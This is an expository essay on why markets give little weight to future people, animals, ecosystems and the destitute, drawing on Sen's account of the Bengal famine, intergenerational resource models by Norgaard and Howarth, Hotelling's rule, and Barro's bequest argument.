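# Who markets leave out: future people, animals, ecosystems and people with nothing to trade

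## How markets count people, and who is left out

In a market, people exchange goods, services and money at prices that buyers and sellers settle among themselves. People trade much of the world's food, housing, land and labor this way. Taking part requires something to offer. A person's endowment is what they own or can sell before any trade takes place, which is mostly land for a landlord and mostly their own labor for most other people. Only wants backed by the means to pay, called effective demand, affect prices, so a person with no money adds nothing to the effective demand for food, however hungry they are.

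Four groups have little or no endowment: people not yet born, animals, ecosystems, and people who own nothing and have nothing to sell. The prices of oil, meat, timber and bread affect all four, but none has much influence on those prices. Economists and political philosophers have long asked whether these groups can count in some other way, through somebody else's money or through the law.

### Ten people and ten sacks of grain

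Suppose ten people live in a village, and each needs one sack of grain a month to stay alive. The harvest supplies ten sacks. Eight villagers each earn $30 a month and want one sack. The ninth earns $300 and keeps pigs. The tenth has no income, no savings and no work.

Willingness to pay is the most a party would give up to get something, and it can't exceed what the party has. Each of the eight would pay up to the full $30 for the sack that keeps them alive. The pig owner would pay far more for her first sack, which she eats. She would pay up to $12 for a second, because feeding it to her pigs adds about $12 to their sale price, and only $8 for a third. The tenth villager badly wants a sack, but his willingness to pay is zero because he has nothing to give for it.

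At a price of $10 the eight buy eight sacks and the pig owner buys two. All the grain sells, and nobody who could pay $10 for another sack wants one. The pigs eat what the tenth villager needed, though nobody cheated him or decided that he should starve.

If a tax on the pig owner gives the tenth villager $15, the village wants eleven sacks at $10 but has only ten, so the price rises until one buyer drops out. Once it passes $12, feeding the second sack to pigs is no longer profitable, and the tenth villager eats. The harvest is the same size and he is no hungrier than before, so he eats only because his endowment has changed.

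Economists have a second measure, willingness to accept, which is the least a party would take as compensation for a loss. The party's wealth doesn't limit this amount. If the tenth villager had begun the month with a sack of his own, he could reasonably refuse any sum to go without grain. The same sack, for the same man with the same need, is therefore worth nothing by willingness to pay and more than any amount of money by willingness to accept. The difference comes entirely from whether he starts out owning the sack or has to buy it.

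### Efficiency, and the price of waiting

Economists, following Vilfredo Pareto, call an outcome efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The village market can be efficient while the tenth villager starves, because every way of feeding him takes grain or money from someone who would rather keep it.

The theorem linking markets to efficiency states that market equilibria are Pareto optimal within the standard model of the rational agent (*Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, 2017). Starvation seldom comes up in the proofs because, as Coles and Hammond point out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993), the usual theory assumes that everybody could survive without trading. Trade in the model harms no consumer, so everybody also survives with trade. The assumption fits a farmer with a full barn, but not anyone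 who lives by selling labor. Coles and Hammond drop it to study equilibria in which some people do not survive.

Policy analysts often use a looser test, which the philosopher Peter Railton (1990) describes in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* as a potential Pareto improvement. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. If willingness to pay measures the gains, moving the second sack from the pigs to the tenth villager fails even this test, because the pig owner loses $12 and the villager can offer her nothing. Railton notes that the test ignores existing inequality and that changes that widen it without limit could pass. Using the test also requires first deciding who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count.

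The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which people mark down a future gain or loss to compare it with one today. At a rate of 5 percent, $105 a year from now counts the same as $100 now, because $100 lent today at 5 percent interest grows to $105. By the same reasoning, a forester gains by leaving a tree uncut for another year if its value will grow by more than 5 percent. Railton accepts that an accurate measurement may require discounting future prices and future willingness to pay, but he objects to discounting welfare the same way. His objection seems right, since a broken leg next year will hurt as much as a broken leg today. The distinction matters most for people whose entire lives lie in the future.

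### Sen's account of famine

The village is invented, but in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) the economist Amartya Sen argued that real famines often work like it. Starvation, on his account, means that some people do not have enough food, which can happen even when there is enough food for everyone. Explaining it therefore requires looking at whether particular people can get the food that exists, and in a market economy that depends on ownership.

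Sen begins with a person's endowment. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993), a restatement of Sen's theory, defines this to include land, tools and animals, as well as skill, labor power and membership of a community. A person can turn this endowment into other goods on certain terms, which Sen calls the exchange entitlement mapping. For a farmer, these terms include the yield of the land; for a laborer, the wage relative to the price of food; and for an unemployed citizen of a welfare state, the rate of benefit. The endowment and these terms together determine the entitlement set, which is every combination of goods the person could legally obtain. If no combination contains enough food, the person will starve without charity or theft.

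Sen writes this formally for the case where everything trades at fixed prices. Let x be the list of quantities a person owns and p the list of prices. The person's entitlement set is every bundle y that costs no more than x is worth, so p·y ≤ p·x. Let F be the set of all bundles with enough food to live on. The person must starve if no bundle is in both sets.

If someone sells only one thing, the most food they can buy is the quantity they sell times its price, divided by the price of food. A laborer with 20 days' work at $2 a day can buy 40 kilos of rice at $1 a kilo. If rice rises to $4, the same work buys 10 kilos. If rice stays at $1 but the laborer gets only five days' work, they can also buy 10 kilos. The size of the harvest affects the laborer only through the price of rice and the amount of work on offer.

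So a person's entitlement set can collapse even when the shops are full of food. Osmani distinguishes four ways this can happen, any of which could affect a fisherman who lives on rice. He may lose his boat, which is a loss of endowment. He may keep the boat but catch too little. He may catch as much as ever, but the price of fish may fall relative to rice. Or, if he depends on a state benefit, it may stop. Sen thinks such benefits explain why rich countries have no famines. Unemployment in Britain and America was so high when he wrote that, in his view, many people there would have starved without social security, whatever the average income.

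The account also distinguishes between people whom a phrase like "the poor" groups together. A sharecropper and a hired farmhand may be equally poor in a normal year, and the farmhand's fixed wage may even be the safer income. But when the price of rice triples, the sharecropper can eat his share of the crop, while the farmhand has to buy rice at the higher price.

Because markets respond to purchasing power, food sometimes leaves a place where people are starving. Large quantities went from Ireland to England during the famine of the 1840s, and Sen found smaller outflows from the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973 and from Bangladesh in 1974. Officials in British India who had read Adam Smith expected trade to bring food in. During the Orissa famine of 1865–66, a commissioner named Ravenshaw was disappointed that private traders had not answered the "urgent demand for grain" in his division.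 People there urgently needed grain, but Smith's argument was about how well trade meets market demand, and people without purchasing power create none.

### Bengal, 1943

Sen's main case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen showed that the Commission's own method gives about 3 million. The Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the winter crop of 1942, and the Japanese occupation of Burma had cut off imports.

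Using mostly the Commission's data, Sen calculated that the rice supply for 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, food per head was about 9 percent higher than in 1941. It was still nearly 7 percent higher without the extra imports that arrived too late, in the last months of 1943.

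The price of rice had changed. By Sen's account, a maund (about 82 pounds) cost 13 to 14 rupees wholesale in Calcutta in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Rural wages hardly rose with it. Sen used farm log books from Birbhum district to reconstruct how much rice an unskilled man's daily wage would buy. The amount fell from about 2.6 seers in December 1941 (a seer is roughly two pounds) to a little over 0.6 in May 1943. By that summer, the price of a haircut bought a barber less than a fifth of the rice it once had.

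Sen called this a "boom famine". The government was paying for military construction on an unprecedented scale, largely by printing money, and people with war incomes bid up the price of food. Official and employers' schemes guaranteed supplies to more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependents. Farmers and traders held back stocks because they expected prices to rise further, and neighboring provinces banned grain exports. Farm laborers mostly did not share in the boom but still had to pay the higher food prices.

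The pattern of destitution fits the theory well. In a survey of 386 villages that Sen used, 1.3 percent of peasant cultivator and sharecropper families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 percent of farm laborer families and 9.6 percent of fishing families. The market was only partly responsible for the fishermen's ruin, because the authorities had removed larger boats from much of the delta to keep them from the Japanese. People died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected, because the law entitled the shopkeepers to the food and gave the starving no claim to it.

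The main challenge is to the supply figures. In a 2011 exchange of letters with Sen, the historian Mark Tauger cited records from two rice research stations where the disease had often cut yields to a tenth of the previous year's. Weather records suggested that it had spread across all of Bengal. He added that Sen's figures rested on crop forecasts made before anyone had measured the harvest. Sen replied that he had used the Commission's adjusted table, which corrected the yield estimates, and that two stations could not represent 27 districts. He also denied ever saying that supply was adequate. He said it had fallen a little, while demand in the war economy had risen a great deal.

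Cormac Ó Gráda, an economist at University College Dublin, takes a view closer to Tauger's in History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. Bengal's rice output barely covered subsistence even in normal years. When officials searched the province for hoarded grain in the summer of 1943, they found very little, which is hard to explain if there was enough food for everyone. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage, though nobody can now establish its size. He thinks Bengal might have coped with it in peacetime, and that the imperial government failed to make up for it. By contrast, *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* concludes that later work has largely supported Sen. A study of soil moisture reported by The Wire found that drought was not to blame, but that finding does not affect the argument about disease. Jungkow and Anderson (2024), in *Reassessing the Bengal Famine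 of 1943*, still count the results of the grain searches among the neglected evidence.

Sen's estimate of the total supply is the weaker part of his case, because it depends on harvest statistics that nobody can check. If the crop was much worse than he thought, scarcity accounted for more of the price rise and war spending for less. Either way, the price determined who went without, and they were largely people whose labor, fish or haircuts no longer bought enough rice.

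### Four reasons for having no bid

Bengal's farm laborers were in nearly the same position as the tenth villager. They could bargain and own property, but they had too little that anyone wanted. Money alone would have saved them if it had come in time. The loss of common land has put people in this position before, and many more could end up in it if machines made human labor worthless.

Money cannot help future people in the same way, because they do not yet exist to receive it. Someone born in 2150 might be rich and willing to pay a high price for an aquifer that farmers are now pumping dry, but cannot pay those farmers to stop. Future people also cannot borrow against what they will earn, or sue a trustee who squanders what was meant for them. They depend on a proxy, a living person or body whose own interests or duties lead it to act for a party that cannot trade.

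Animals do exist now, and many of them can plainly suffer. But the law almost everywhere treats farm animals as property, so they enter the market as goods. In the village, the pigs got the last sack of grain because their owner expected to sell pork. If pork had been cheaper, they would have gone without, and their hunger would have affected the price no more than the tenth villager's did. An animal's pain affects a price only when it lowers the yield or when some buyer cares about it.

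It is unclear whether markets can leave out an ecosystem, because an ecosystem may have no interests of its own. Draining a marsh harms the people who fish there and the birds that nest there. Whether it also harms the marsh depends on what counts as an interest. Some philosophers tie interests to experience and conclude that it does not, since a marsh feels nothing. Others hold that any living system can flourish or decline and so has a good of its own. If the first group is right, a market that undervalues marshes fails only people and animals.

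People disagree about what could give any of these parties weight in a market, and three views stand out. One is that markets serve whoever received rights first, so a party lacks weight because nobody assigned it any rights. Another is that living owners and heirs already act for the absent, because neglecting them would cost the owners money or hurt people they love. The bleakest is that rights last only as long as other people need or fear those who hold them.

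## The view that markets serve whoever was given rights first

People come to a market with property they already hold. If buyers and sellers are well informed and polluters pay for the damage they do, trade will put that property to efficient use, whoever started with it. On this view, making markets work better would not help future people, animals or the destitute, because they would still have nothing to trade.

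In the World Bank discussion paper *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity* (1991), the economist Richard Norgaard asks readers to imagine two countries with the same population and the same land, equipment and schooling. People share these resources fairly equally in the first country, but a few people have most of them in the second. If markets work perfectly in both, the first country will produce rice, chicken and bicycles for everyone, and the second will produce beans for the poor and beef and cars for the rich. Both economies are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either.

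Norgaard (1986) had already applied the point to time in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, observing that if only the present generation holds rights to resources, it is efficient for that generation to use them all up. An owner who leaves a barrel of oil in the ground gives up that barrel, and the unborn cannot pay for it. Someone born several generations from now also cannot offer labor, which is what most poor people sell. The only thing such a person could trade, even hypothetically, is a claim on the resources themselves.

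### Two generations and 21 tons of coal

Howarth and Norgaard (1990), in *Intergenerational Resource Rights, Efficiency, and Social Optimality*, turned this observation into a model in which older and younger generations overlap for a time and can trade only then. They varied how much of a finite resource each generation owned and found that each division of ownership had its own efficient pattern of use.

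A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a village has 21 tons of coal to last two winters. The older generation lives through both winters and the younger only through the second. Each generation has 12 sacks of grain for each winter it is alive. Coal keeps from one winter to the next, but grain does not. A generation's welfare in a winter is ln(coal) + ln(grain), so in the second winter, when the two can trade, each spends half its wealth on coal and half on grain.

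Let A be the number of tons of coal the older generation owns at the start, and f the number it burns each winter. It burns the same amount in both winters because stored coal loses nothing. In the second winter there are 24 sacks of grain and 21 − f tons of coal, so a ton trades for 24/(21 − f) sacks. At that price, the older generation's spending matches its means when f = (21 + 2A)/7.

| | The older own all 21 tons | The younger own 3.5 tons | The younger own 7 tons |
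|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation burns, each winter | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Younger generation burns | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Price of a ton, first winter (sacks) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Price of a ton, second winter (sacks) | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Interest rate between winters | 50% | 23% | 0% |

When the older generation owns all the coal, the younger has to give half its grain for 3 tons, but when the younger generation owns 7 tons, it buys none. The interest rate equals the rise in the price of coal, because nobody would lend grain for less than they could earn by storing coal. When the younger generation owns more of the coal, the older burns less in the first winter. This makes coal more expensive that winter and cheaper the next, so the interest rate is lower.

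All three outcomes are efficient, because any change that helped one generation would hurt the other. If the younger generation had no grain to sell, the older would burn 10.5 tons of coal each winter and leave none, and that would be efficient too. People born after the owners have died are in the same position unless someone in between buys coal to resell to them.

Norgaard's World Bank paper includes a fuller version with labor, capital and three periods, each half a lifetime long. The first generation owns all the capital and all four units of the resource. In the middle period, when both generations are alive, it sells the second generation what is left of the resource. In this version the government transfers income from the first generation rather than reassigning the resource. With no transfer, the economy uses 2.26 units of the resource in the first period and 0.12 in the last, when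 the interest rate is 96 percent. With a transfer of 1.5 units of output, it uses 1.79 units in the first period and 0.53 in the last, when the interest rate is 37 percent.

The second generation is about as well off as the first only when the transfer reaches roughly 1.5, or about 65 percent of everything it consumes. That figure depends on the assumptions, including no technical progress. With technical progress, a smaller transfer would be enough, but the main result would still hold that efficient prices and rates of use depend on who owns what.

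Later generations can be left out of the market without being ruined. In *Exhaustible Resource Allocation, Intergenerational Equity, and Sustainability*, Knapp added a permanent supply of solar energy to a similar model. In his main example, the market uses up the exhaustible resource by the sixteenth period, and living standards fall until then and stay level afterwards. Knapp also found that the market could use up the resource much faster than a planner would, even if the planner gave less weight to later generations by discounting their welfare at 10 percent.

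### What the discount rate cannot decide

People who worry about the future often want governments to use a lower discount rate, so that distant benefits count for more. Howarth and Norgaard (1992), in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Social Discount Rate*, argue that this treats the discount rate as a cause when it is a result of how much the older generation transfers to the younger. In their model, a public agency manages a resource, and the outcome is efficient only if the agency discounts at the market rate of interest. Between the second and third periods, that rate is 65 percent with no transfer and 33 percent with the transfer that maximizes total welfare.

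The same thing happens in the coal village. Suppose a barn repair takes one sack of grain in the first winter and saves 1.3 sacks in the second. The repair is worth making at an interest rate of 23 percent but not at 50 percent. An analyst therefore has to know how the generations share the coal before choosing a discount rate, and cannot use the rate to work out how they should share it.

Lowering the interest rate by decree can also backfire. Norgaard points out that cheap credit makes it less expensive to buy equipment for extracting resources and to replace a diverse rainforest with a single-species plantation. He compares it to helping the poor with cheap food in a country where most of the poor are farmers.

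A government that could not arrange transfers might keep more of the resource in the ground for the younger generation, but this would help them much less than owning the resource would. Howarth and Norgaard calculated the effect of conservation when the aim is to help the worse-off generation as much as possible. The agency cuts extraction in the first period from 2.14 units to 0.36, yet the second generation's welfare rises only from 2.19 to 2.63 on the model's scale. A transfer of income could have brought both generations to 4.22. Conservation does less partly because the agency divides its revenue among everyone alive, so the older generation collects half the proceeds in the middle period. The younger generation also still starts out with no capital.

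### Why pricing pollution may not help

Economists usually blame environmental damage on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The standard remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it. Norgaard accepts that this makes an economy more efficient but argues that it can speed up depletion. His example is oil on public land in the United States. Much of it was still in the ground, he wrote, mainly because nobody had settled how to compensate the people harmed by the environmental effects of drilling, and very little because anyone wanted to save oil for later generations. With a fair compensation scheme in place, the companies would drill.

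Norgaard claims only that this can happen. A tax on the damage from burning oil would normally slow its use, and he agrees that counting a forest's unpriced services often favors keeping the forest. But such calculations use the values of people alive now. An economist might value wildlife in East Africa by what tourists will pay to fly there and see it. Norgaard suggests that if future people had a right to that wildlife, protecting it might require drastic cuts in greenhouse gases and far fewer flights, and the tourists' spending would be a poor guide to its value.

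### Wolf's argument from Eden

In *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, the philosopher Clark Wolf (1996) starts from the modest moral premise that it is wrong to needlessly deprive later people of the means to meet their basic needs. He then asks whether a free market would prevent this. In his example, two people, Adam and Eve, own fields that yield manna and forests that yield wood. Each year they trade until the outcome is efficient.

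Adam and Eve could also work the land harder, which would make them richer for ninety years and then ruin it. Trade would still be efficient every year, including during the collapse. The usual theorem about markets is about ways of dividing what an economy has at one time, and it gives no reason to prefer a steady series of years to a declining one. Adam and Eve would have a selfish reason to hold back only if they expected to live through the collapse and did not discount it heavily. Wolf adds that parents who cared mainly about their own children might still deplete the land if the good years would last several generations, because their children would enjoy those years too.

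Wolf considers two replies on behalf of markets. One comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who argued in 1931 that owners conserve a scarce resource because they expect its price to rise. Wolf answers that prices reflect what buyers can pay, and that Hotelling assumes future buyers will be able to pay more. If owners expect depletion to make people poorer, they should expect lower prices and sell now, even though conserving the resource would then do the most good. Wolf also argues that owners and managers are mortal and often need money soon. This point is weaker, because an owner who needs money can sell the resource to someone more patient. The first point applies however patient the owners are, and it raises the same problem as the case of the starving villager, with future buyers in the villager's place.

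The other reply is that people will invent substitutes for scarce resources. As copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people have more reason to find something that does the same job. The economist Julian Simon concluded that resources are in effect infinite, because what matters is the service that copper provides and human ingenuity has no limit. Wolf agrees that high prices encourage invention but denies that they guarantee it. High prices cannot produce a substitute for clean air if none is possible, and inventors have little incentive to meet the needs of people without money. New technology also causes harms that its inventors did not foresee, such as the smog that cars brought to Los Angeles and Mexico City. These objections refute Simon's claim that substitutes will always appear, but they do not show that substitutes will usually fail to appear, so judging how much danger future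 people are in still requires evidence.

Wolf does not conclude that societies should abandon markets. Governments may do no better, and he takes seriously the economists who think political limits on markets usually fail. But he judges that environmental law has a better record of conserving resources than free markets.

### Giving the absent an endowment

If a party has little influence in a market because it owns nothing, the obvious remedy is to give it something to own. This works well for the destitute, who can collect money and spend it themselves. For future people, Norgaard proposes transfers such as setting aside natural resources, protecting environments and educating the young. He thinks analysts can judge projects better by imagining how the economy would run if future people had more rights. But he thinks sustainable development ultimately requires societies to transfer and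 enforce those rights, or to care enough about the future to behave differently now. Deciding what to transfer is also hard. A right to the rainforest could mean a right to particular species, to their genes, or to the carbon in the trees, and it could belong to one people, one nation or everyone.

Howarth and Norgaard give a reason why the living might agree to a compulsory transfer. In one version of their model, parents care only about their own children and voluntarily give them 1.07 units of income. That is also the best amount if only the parents' preferences count, though the children, who care only about themselves, would gain from a larger transfer. In another version, people care about everyone's children equally. Each person's gift then makes almost no difference to the next generation as a whole, so nobody gives anything. Parents and children would all prefer that everyone gave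 1.07 rather than nothing, so the parents would support a government that made everyone contribute.

Enforcement is harder. In the coal village, the younger generation's 7 tons have to sit untouched through the first winter, before that generation exists, so some living person has to guard the coal from others who want to burn it. Weikard (1997), in *Property Rights and Resource Allocation in an Overlapping Generations Model*, concludes that future generations in practice have no property rights, because only the living can protect what they own. Public agencies or resource funds can hold property for them, but living people run these and can change their rules. Making a river or a forest its own legal owner raises the same difficulty, since a person has to go to court on its behalf.

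Weikard also modeled what happens when each new generation rejects the existing division of property and bargains with its parents over what is left of a resource. With the numbers he chose, if the newcomers always win a fifth of the remaining stock, less than 1 percent of the original stock is left when the eleventh generation arrives. If they win four-fifths, about 4 percent is left. Stronger bargaining by the young helps later generations a little, but each generation bargains for itself and uses up part of the stock before the next can object.

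## The view that owners and heirs act for the absent

In the coal village, someone living had to guard the younger generation's coal through the first winter. An owner might do so for profit. If she expects a good price next winter, she has a reason to burn less coal herself and to keep other people away from it, whether or not she cares who buys it. Parents also have a reason to save resources, because they want their children to live well. If these motives are strong enough, owners and parents already act in the market for people who do not yet exist, and those people's wants affect the price of oil, land and timber.

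### Hotelling's rule

When Hotelling (1931) wrote, conservationists were complaining that companies sold minerals too cheaply and used them up too fast. He replied that many of these companies were monopolies, which charge high prices and sell less. He also worked out how fast competing owners would sell.

An owner can sell a barrel of oil now and lend out the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it next year. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014) illustrates the choice with oil at $100 a barrel and interest at 5 percent. If owners expect a price of $110 next year, waiting earns them $10 a barrel and selling earns them $5, so they wait. This reduces today's supply and raises today's price until it reaches about $105, where selling and waiting earn the same.

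If extraction is costly, owners compare the profit on each barrel. This profit, the price minus the extraction cost, is the scarcity rent, and it reflects what the oil would be worth if left for later. Hotelling's rule is that an owner holds a resource back only if she expects its scarcity rent to rise at least as fast as the rate of interest. Since everyone would wait if the rent were going to rise faster than that and sell if it were going to rise more slowly, competition should in theory push today's price to the point where the rent rises at exactly the rate of interest. The Minneapolis Fed found that actual prices do not fit the rule.

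Suppose competing owners hold 100 units of oil that cost nothing to extract. There are two periods, and in each the price is 100 minus the quantity sold. If owners sell q units now, today's price is 100 − q. They have 100 − q units left for later, so the later price is 100 − (100 − q), which is simply q. With interest at 10 percent, the later price must be 1.1 times today's:

q = 1.1 × (100 − q)

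This gives 2.1q = 110, so owners sell about 52.4 units now and 47.6 later. The price rises 10 percent, from 47.6 to 52.4.

Suppose that later buyers will pay 20 more per unit at any quantity, so that the later price is 120 minus the quantity sold. Owners who foresee this sell only 42.9 units now and keep 57.1 for later. Today's price rises from 47.6 to 57.1, so drivers today pay a fifth more per unit because of what people will want later, and some of those people may not have been born yet.

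But owners respond only to what later buyers can pay. If those buyers could pay only half as much as in the first example, owners would sell about 69 units now and leave 31. This illustrates Wolf's objection to Hotelling with numbers. The rule also held in the coal village, whichever generation owned the coal.

### Selling to someone younger

Many resources will be in the ground when their present owners die. An owner can still profit from later demand by selling the resource to someone who will live longer.

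Suppose a copper deposit will be worth $100,000 to a mining company in sixty years and produces nothing until then. At 5 percent interest, it is worth about $5,350 today, because that sum would grow to $100,000 by then. A sixty-year-old can buy the deposit at that price and sell it at eighty for about $14,200. The next owner can sell it twenty years later for about $37,700, and the third owner can sell it to the mining company. Each owner earns 5 percent a year, and only the last has to be alive when the company wants the copper.

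The first owner does not have to wait to benefit. If investors learn this year that the copper will be worth twice as much as they thought, the deposit's price doubles at once. Likewise, a seventy-year-old farmer who lets the soil wash away will get less for the farm, provided buyers can see the damage. The incentive to prevent harm is weaker when the harm is distant, because a loss of $100,000 in sixty years takes only about $5,350 off today's price.

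The essay *Property Rights and Natural Resource Management* uses the resale argument against the economist Robert Solow, who said in 1973 that markets may allocate resources badly over time because the future brings no endowment to them. The essay answers that speculators represent the future, whose endowment is "what the speculator expects the future to be willing to pay." It compares a speculator to a distributor who raises the price of oranges in Florida by buying them there to supply New Yorkers.

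The comparison is good, but it also supports Solow's point. The distributor brings no oranges to a New Yorker without money. Likewise, a speculator gives later people a chance to buy copper but keeps the proceeds, so those people still have no endowment.

### Owners compared with voters and open access

The essay also argues that private owners will save more than voters would. Suppose a copper mine would yield $100,000 if a company dug it now, and five people think that saving it for later is worth $60,000, $70,000, $90,000, $120,000 and $150,000 in today's money. In a vote, digging wins by three to two, even if all five vote for what they think is best for society, because the middle opinion decides the result. An auction gives the mine to whoever is most optimistic about its future value, if that person can raise the money, so the fifth person can outbid the mining company and leave the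 copper alone.

Selfish voters would save even less, because they would not live to enjoy the copper and could not sell their share of the decision. People not yet born also cannot vote for a politician who preserves a resource for them.

This benefits later people, but the highest bidder is also the person most likely to have overestimated the mine's future value. If the bid was too high, people alive now go without copper that would have done them more good. The essay accepts this risk, noting that the speculator shares the loss. It says futures markets would weaken the effect, because pessimists could then bet on lower prices and push today's price down. It also concedes that government agencies may keep larger stocks than private owners would, particularly of timber, because officials want bigger budgets and pay no interest on the trees they leave standing.

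The case for ownership is stronger when the alternative is that anyone can take what they like. If several companies drill into the same oil field, each can pump the oil that the others leave behind. Each therefore pumps quickly, which can reduce the total amount they recover. In the example with 100 units, if nobody could store oil above ground, they would pump all of it in the first period.

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, took a historical example from the work of the anthropologists Eleanor Leacock and Frank Speck. When the Montagnais people around Quebec hunted mainly for their own food, overhunting mattered little, and Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in accounts from the 1630s and 1640s. The fur trade then made beavers much more valuable. By 1723 hunters were marking trees at the edges of their own grounds, and by mid-century these territories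 were fairly stable.

In Labrador, some families divided their land into quarters and hunted in a different one each year. They kept a central tract in reserve for years when the regular hunting failed. Demsetz argued that a hunter has little reason to spare an animal if the next hunter will kill it, and that people establish property when the gains outweigh the burden of keeping others out. Similar property rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where animals wandered widely and had little commercial value. The pattern fits his theory, though he acknowledged that a rigorous test would need much more evidence.

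These hunters protected the stock of beavers so they could keep killing them. An owner's interest in a species can save it from extinction without sparing any animal pain, and no buyers paid more for better treatment of beavers, as shoppers now do for eggs from uncaged hens. The early rules did let a starving person kill and eat a beaver from someone else's lodge if they left the fur and tail for the owner, while Bengal's law gave the hungry no such claim on a shopkeeper's rice.

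Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would always overcome scarcity, but that it needed the right institutions. MasterResource quotes a passage from his 1996 book in which he wanted governments to set general, impersonal rules and let people decide for themselves what to produce and consume. *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism* quotes his belief that people and firms pursuing their own welfare under fair rules will produce enough for progress to continue. One of his rules, that everyone should pay the full cost their activities impose on others, is hard to apply when the people harmed are not yet born.

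Some philosophers would argue that owners have a duty, as well as a self-interested reason, to conserve land. John Locke held that people may claim unowned land if they leave "enough and as good" for others. According to Schmidtz, most theorists think these others include people not yet born. An owner who accepts this has a reason to conserve land even when doing so is unprofitable.

### Families that behave like one household

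Unlike a speculator, who saves copper for whoever can pay, a parent may save it for a child who can pay nothing. Barro (1974) applied this kind of family concern to public debt in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, where he asked whether government borrowing makes people richer when somebody must later pay taxes to cover the debt. He argued that it makes no difference if people die before the taxes fall due, provided that gifts or bequests connect each generation to the next.

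Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, sets out the argument step by step. In the simplest case, each parent has one child. Let V be the welfare a person gets from their own consumption over a lifetime, and let U be their total welfare, which includes their concern for the child. If the parent gives the child's total welfare a weight of b, between 0 and 1, then:

U(parent) = V(parent) + b × U(child)

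The child's total welfare includes the grandchild's in the same way, so U(child) can be replaced with V(child) + b × U(grandchild). Repeating this step gives:

U(parent) = V(parent) + b × V(child) + b² × V(grandchild) + b³ × V(great-grandchild) + …

In dynastic altruism, the parent cares directly only about the child but acts as if she cared about every later generation, giving each one less weight than the one before. A single household that lived forever and discounted its future welfare would make the same choices. If b is 0.75, a grandchild's consumption has a weight of 0.56 and a great-grandchild's 0.42. By the tenth generation after the parent, the weight is about 0.06.

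This partly answers Wolf's worry about parents who ruin the land because their children will die before the collapse. Adam and Eve's children would suffer from knowing what would happen to their descendants, so Adam and Eve would care about it too. If generations are thirty years apart, a collapse after ninety years would first affect the great-grandchildren, whose losses would matter to Adam and Eve a little under half as much as their own.

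In this model, parents' concern for their children also determines the interest rate. Groth shows that if parents leave bequests and there is no technical progress, the interest rate settles at the rate at which parents discount their children's welfare. With one child each and b at 0.75, that is 33 percent a generation, or just under 1 percent a year. If b were 0.5, it would be 100 percent a generation, and by Hotelling's rule owners would use up a small oil deposit faster. If each period in the oil example lasted a generation, they would sell 57 units in the first period when b was 0.75 and 67 when it was 0.5.

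Barro's conclusion about government debt follows from the parent's choice of bequest. Suppose a parent has $100,000 and her child will have $40,000 of his own and, for simplicity, no children. She values consumption by its logarithm and gives the child's welfare a weight of 0.75. Of their combined $140,000, she wants to spend $80,000 herself and leave him with $60,000, so she bequeaths $20,000. The table shows, in thousands of dollars and ignoring interest, what happens when the government moves money between them.

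| Government policy | Parent has | Child has before bequest | Bequest | Parent spends | Child spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Gives the parent 10 and taxes the child 10 | 110 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Taxes the parent 10 and gives the child 10 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Taxes the parent 30 and gives the child 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The second row works like government debt, which lowers the parent's taxes and raises the child's. She saves the extra $10,000 for him. Schwartz (2018), in *Public Principles and Economic Legacy*, quotes Barro's explanation that a parent who leaves a bequest could already have kept more for herself and decided against it, so the debt gives her no new option.

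Families would undo help for later generations in the same way. In the third row, the parent cuts her bequest by exactly what the government gives her child. The transfers that Norgaard proposes would therefore have no effect in such a family until they exceeded what the parent already meant to leave. In the last row, the transfer exceeds that amount, and the parent would like to take back $10,000 but cannot leave less than zero.

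### What the arguments assume

Hotelling's rule and the resale argument assume that owners have secure title, can predict later demand, and can borrow or sell on reasonable terms. Changing one assumption at a time in the oil example shows how much each matters.

| Situation | Units sold now | Units left for later |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 52 | 48 |
| Owners have a one-in-four chance of losing their title before the later period | 59 | 41 |
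| Owners can borrow only at 50 percent and cannot sell to anyone more patient | 60 | 40 |
| Owners wrongly expect later buyers to pay half as much | 69 | 31 |
| Anyone can pump the oil | 100 | 0 |

Mistaken owners eventually discover that they lost money by selling most of the oil at 31, when it would have sold for 69 later. But they cannot put the oil back, so later buyers have to manage with less.

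The property-rights case also needs secure title and owners who can exclude others and sell freely. A hunting family can patrol a forest territory, but nobody can exclude others from using the air. The auction argument works only if someone who expects a high future price can raise enough money to outbid those who want to use the resource now.

Barro's result depends on parents who foresee their descendants' taxes and incomes and who leave a positive bequest. Barro acknowledged that if some families leave nothing, the effect of debt depends on how many do so. A parent in such a family may want to spend some of her child's future income, but the law does not let her leave him her debts. Government borrowing lets her do it, because she pays less tax and he pays more. *Debt Versus Tax Financing of Government Spending* (1980), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, considers the weakest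 assumption to be that each family can swap bequests for public debt one for one, although it still finds Barro's conclusion plausible in the long run.

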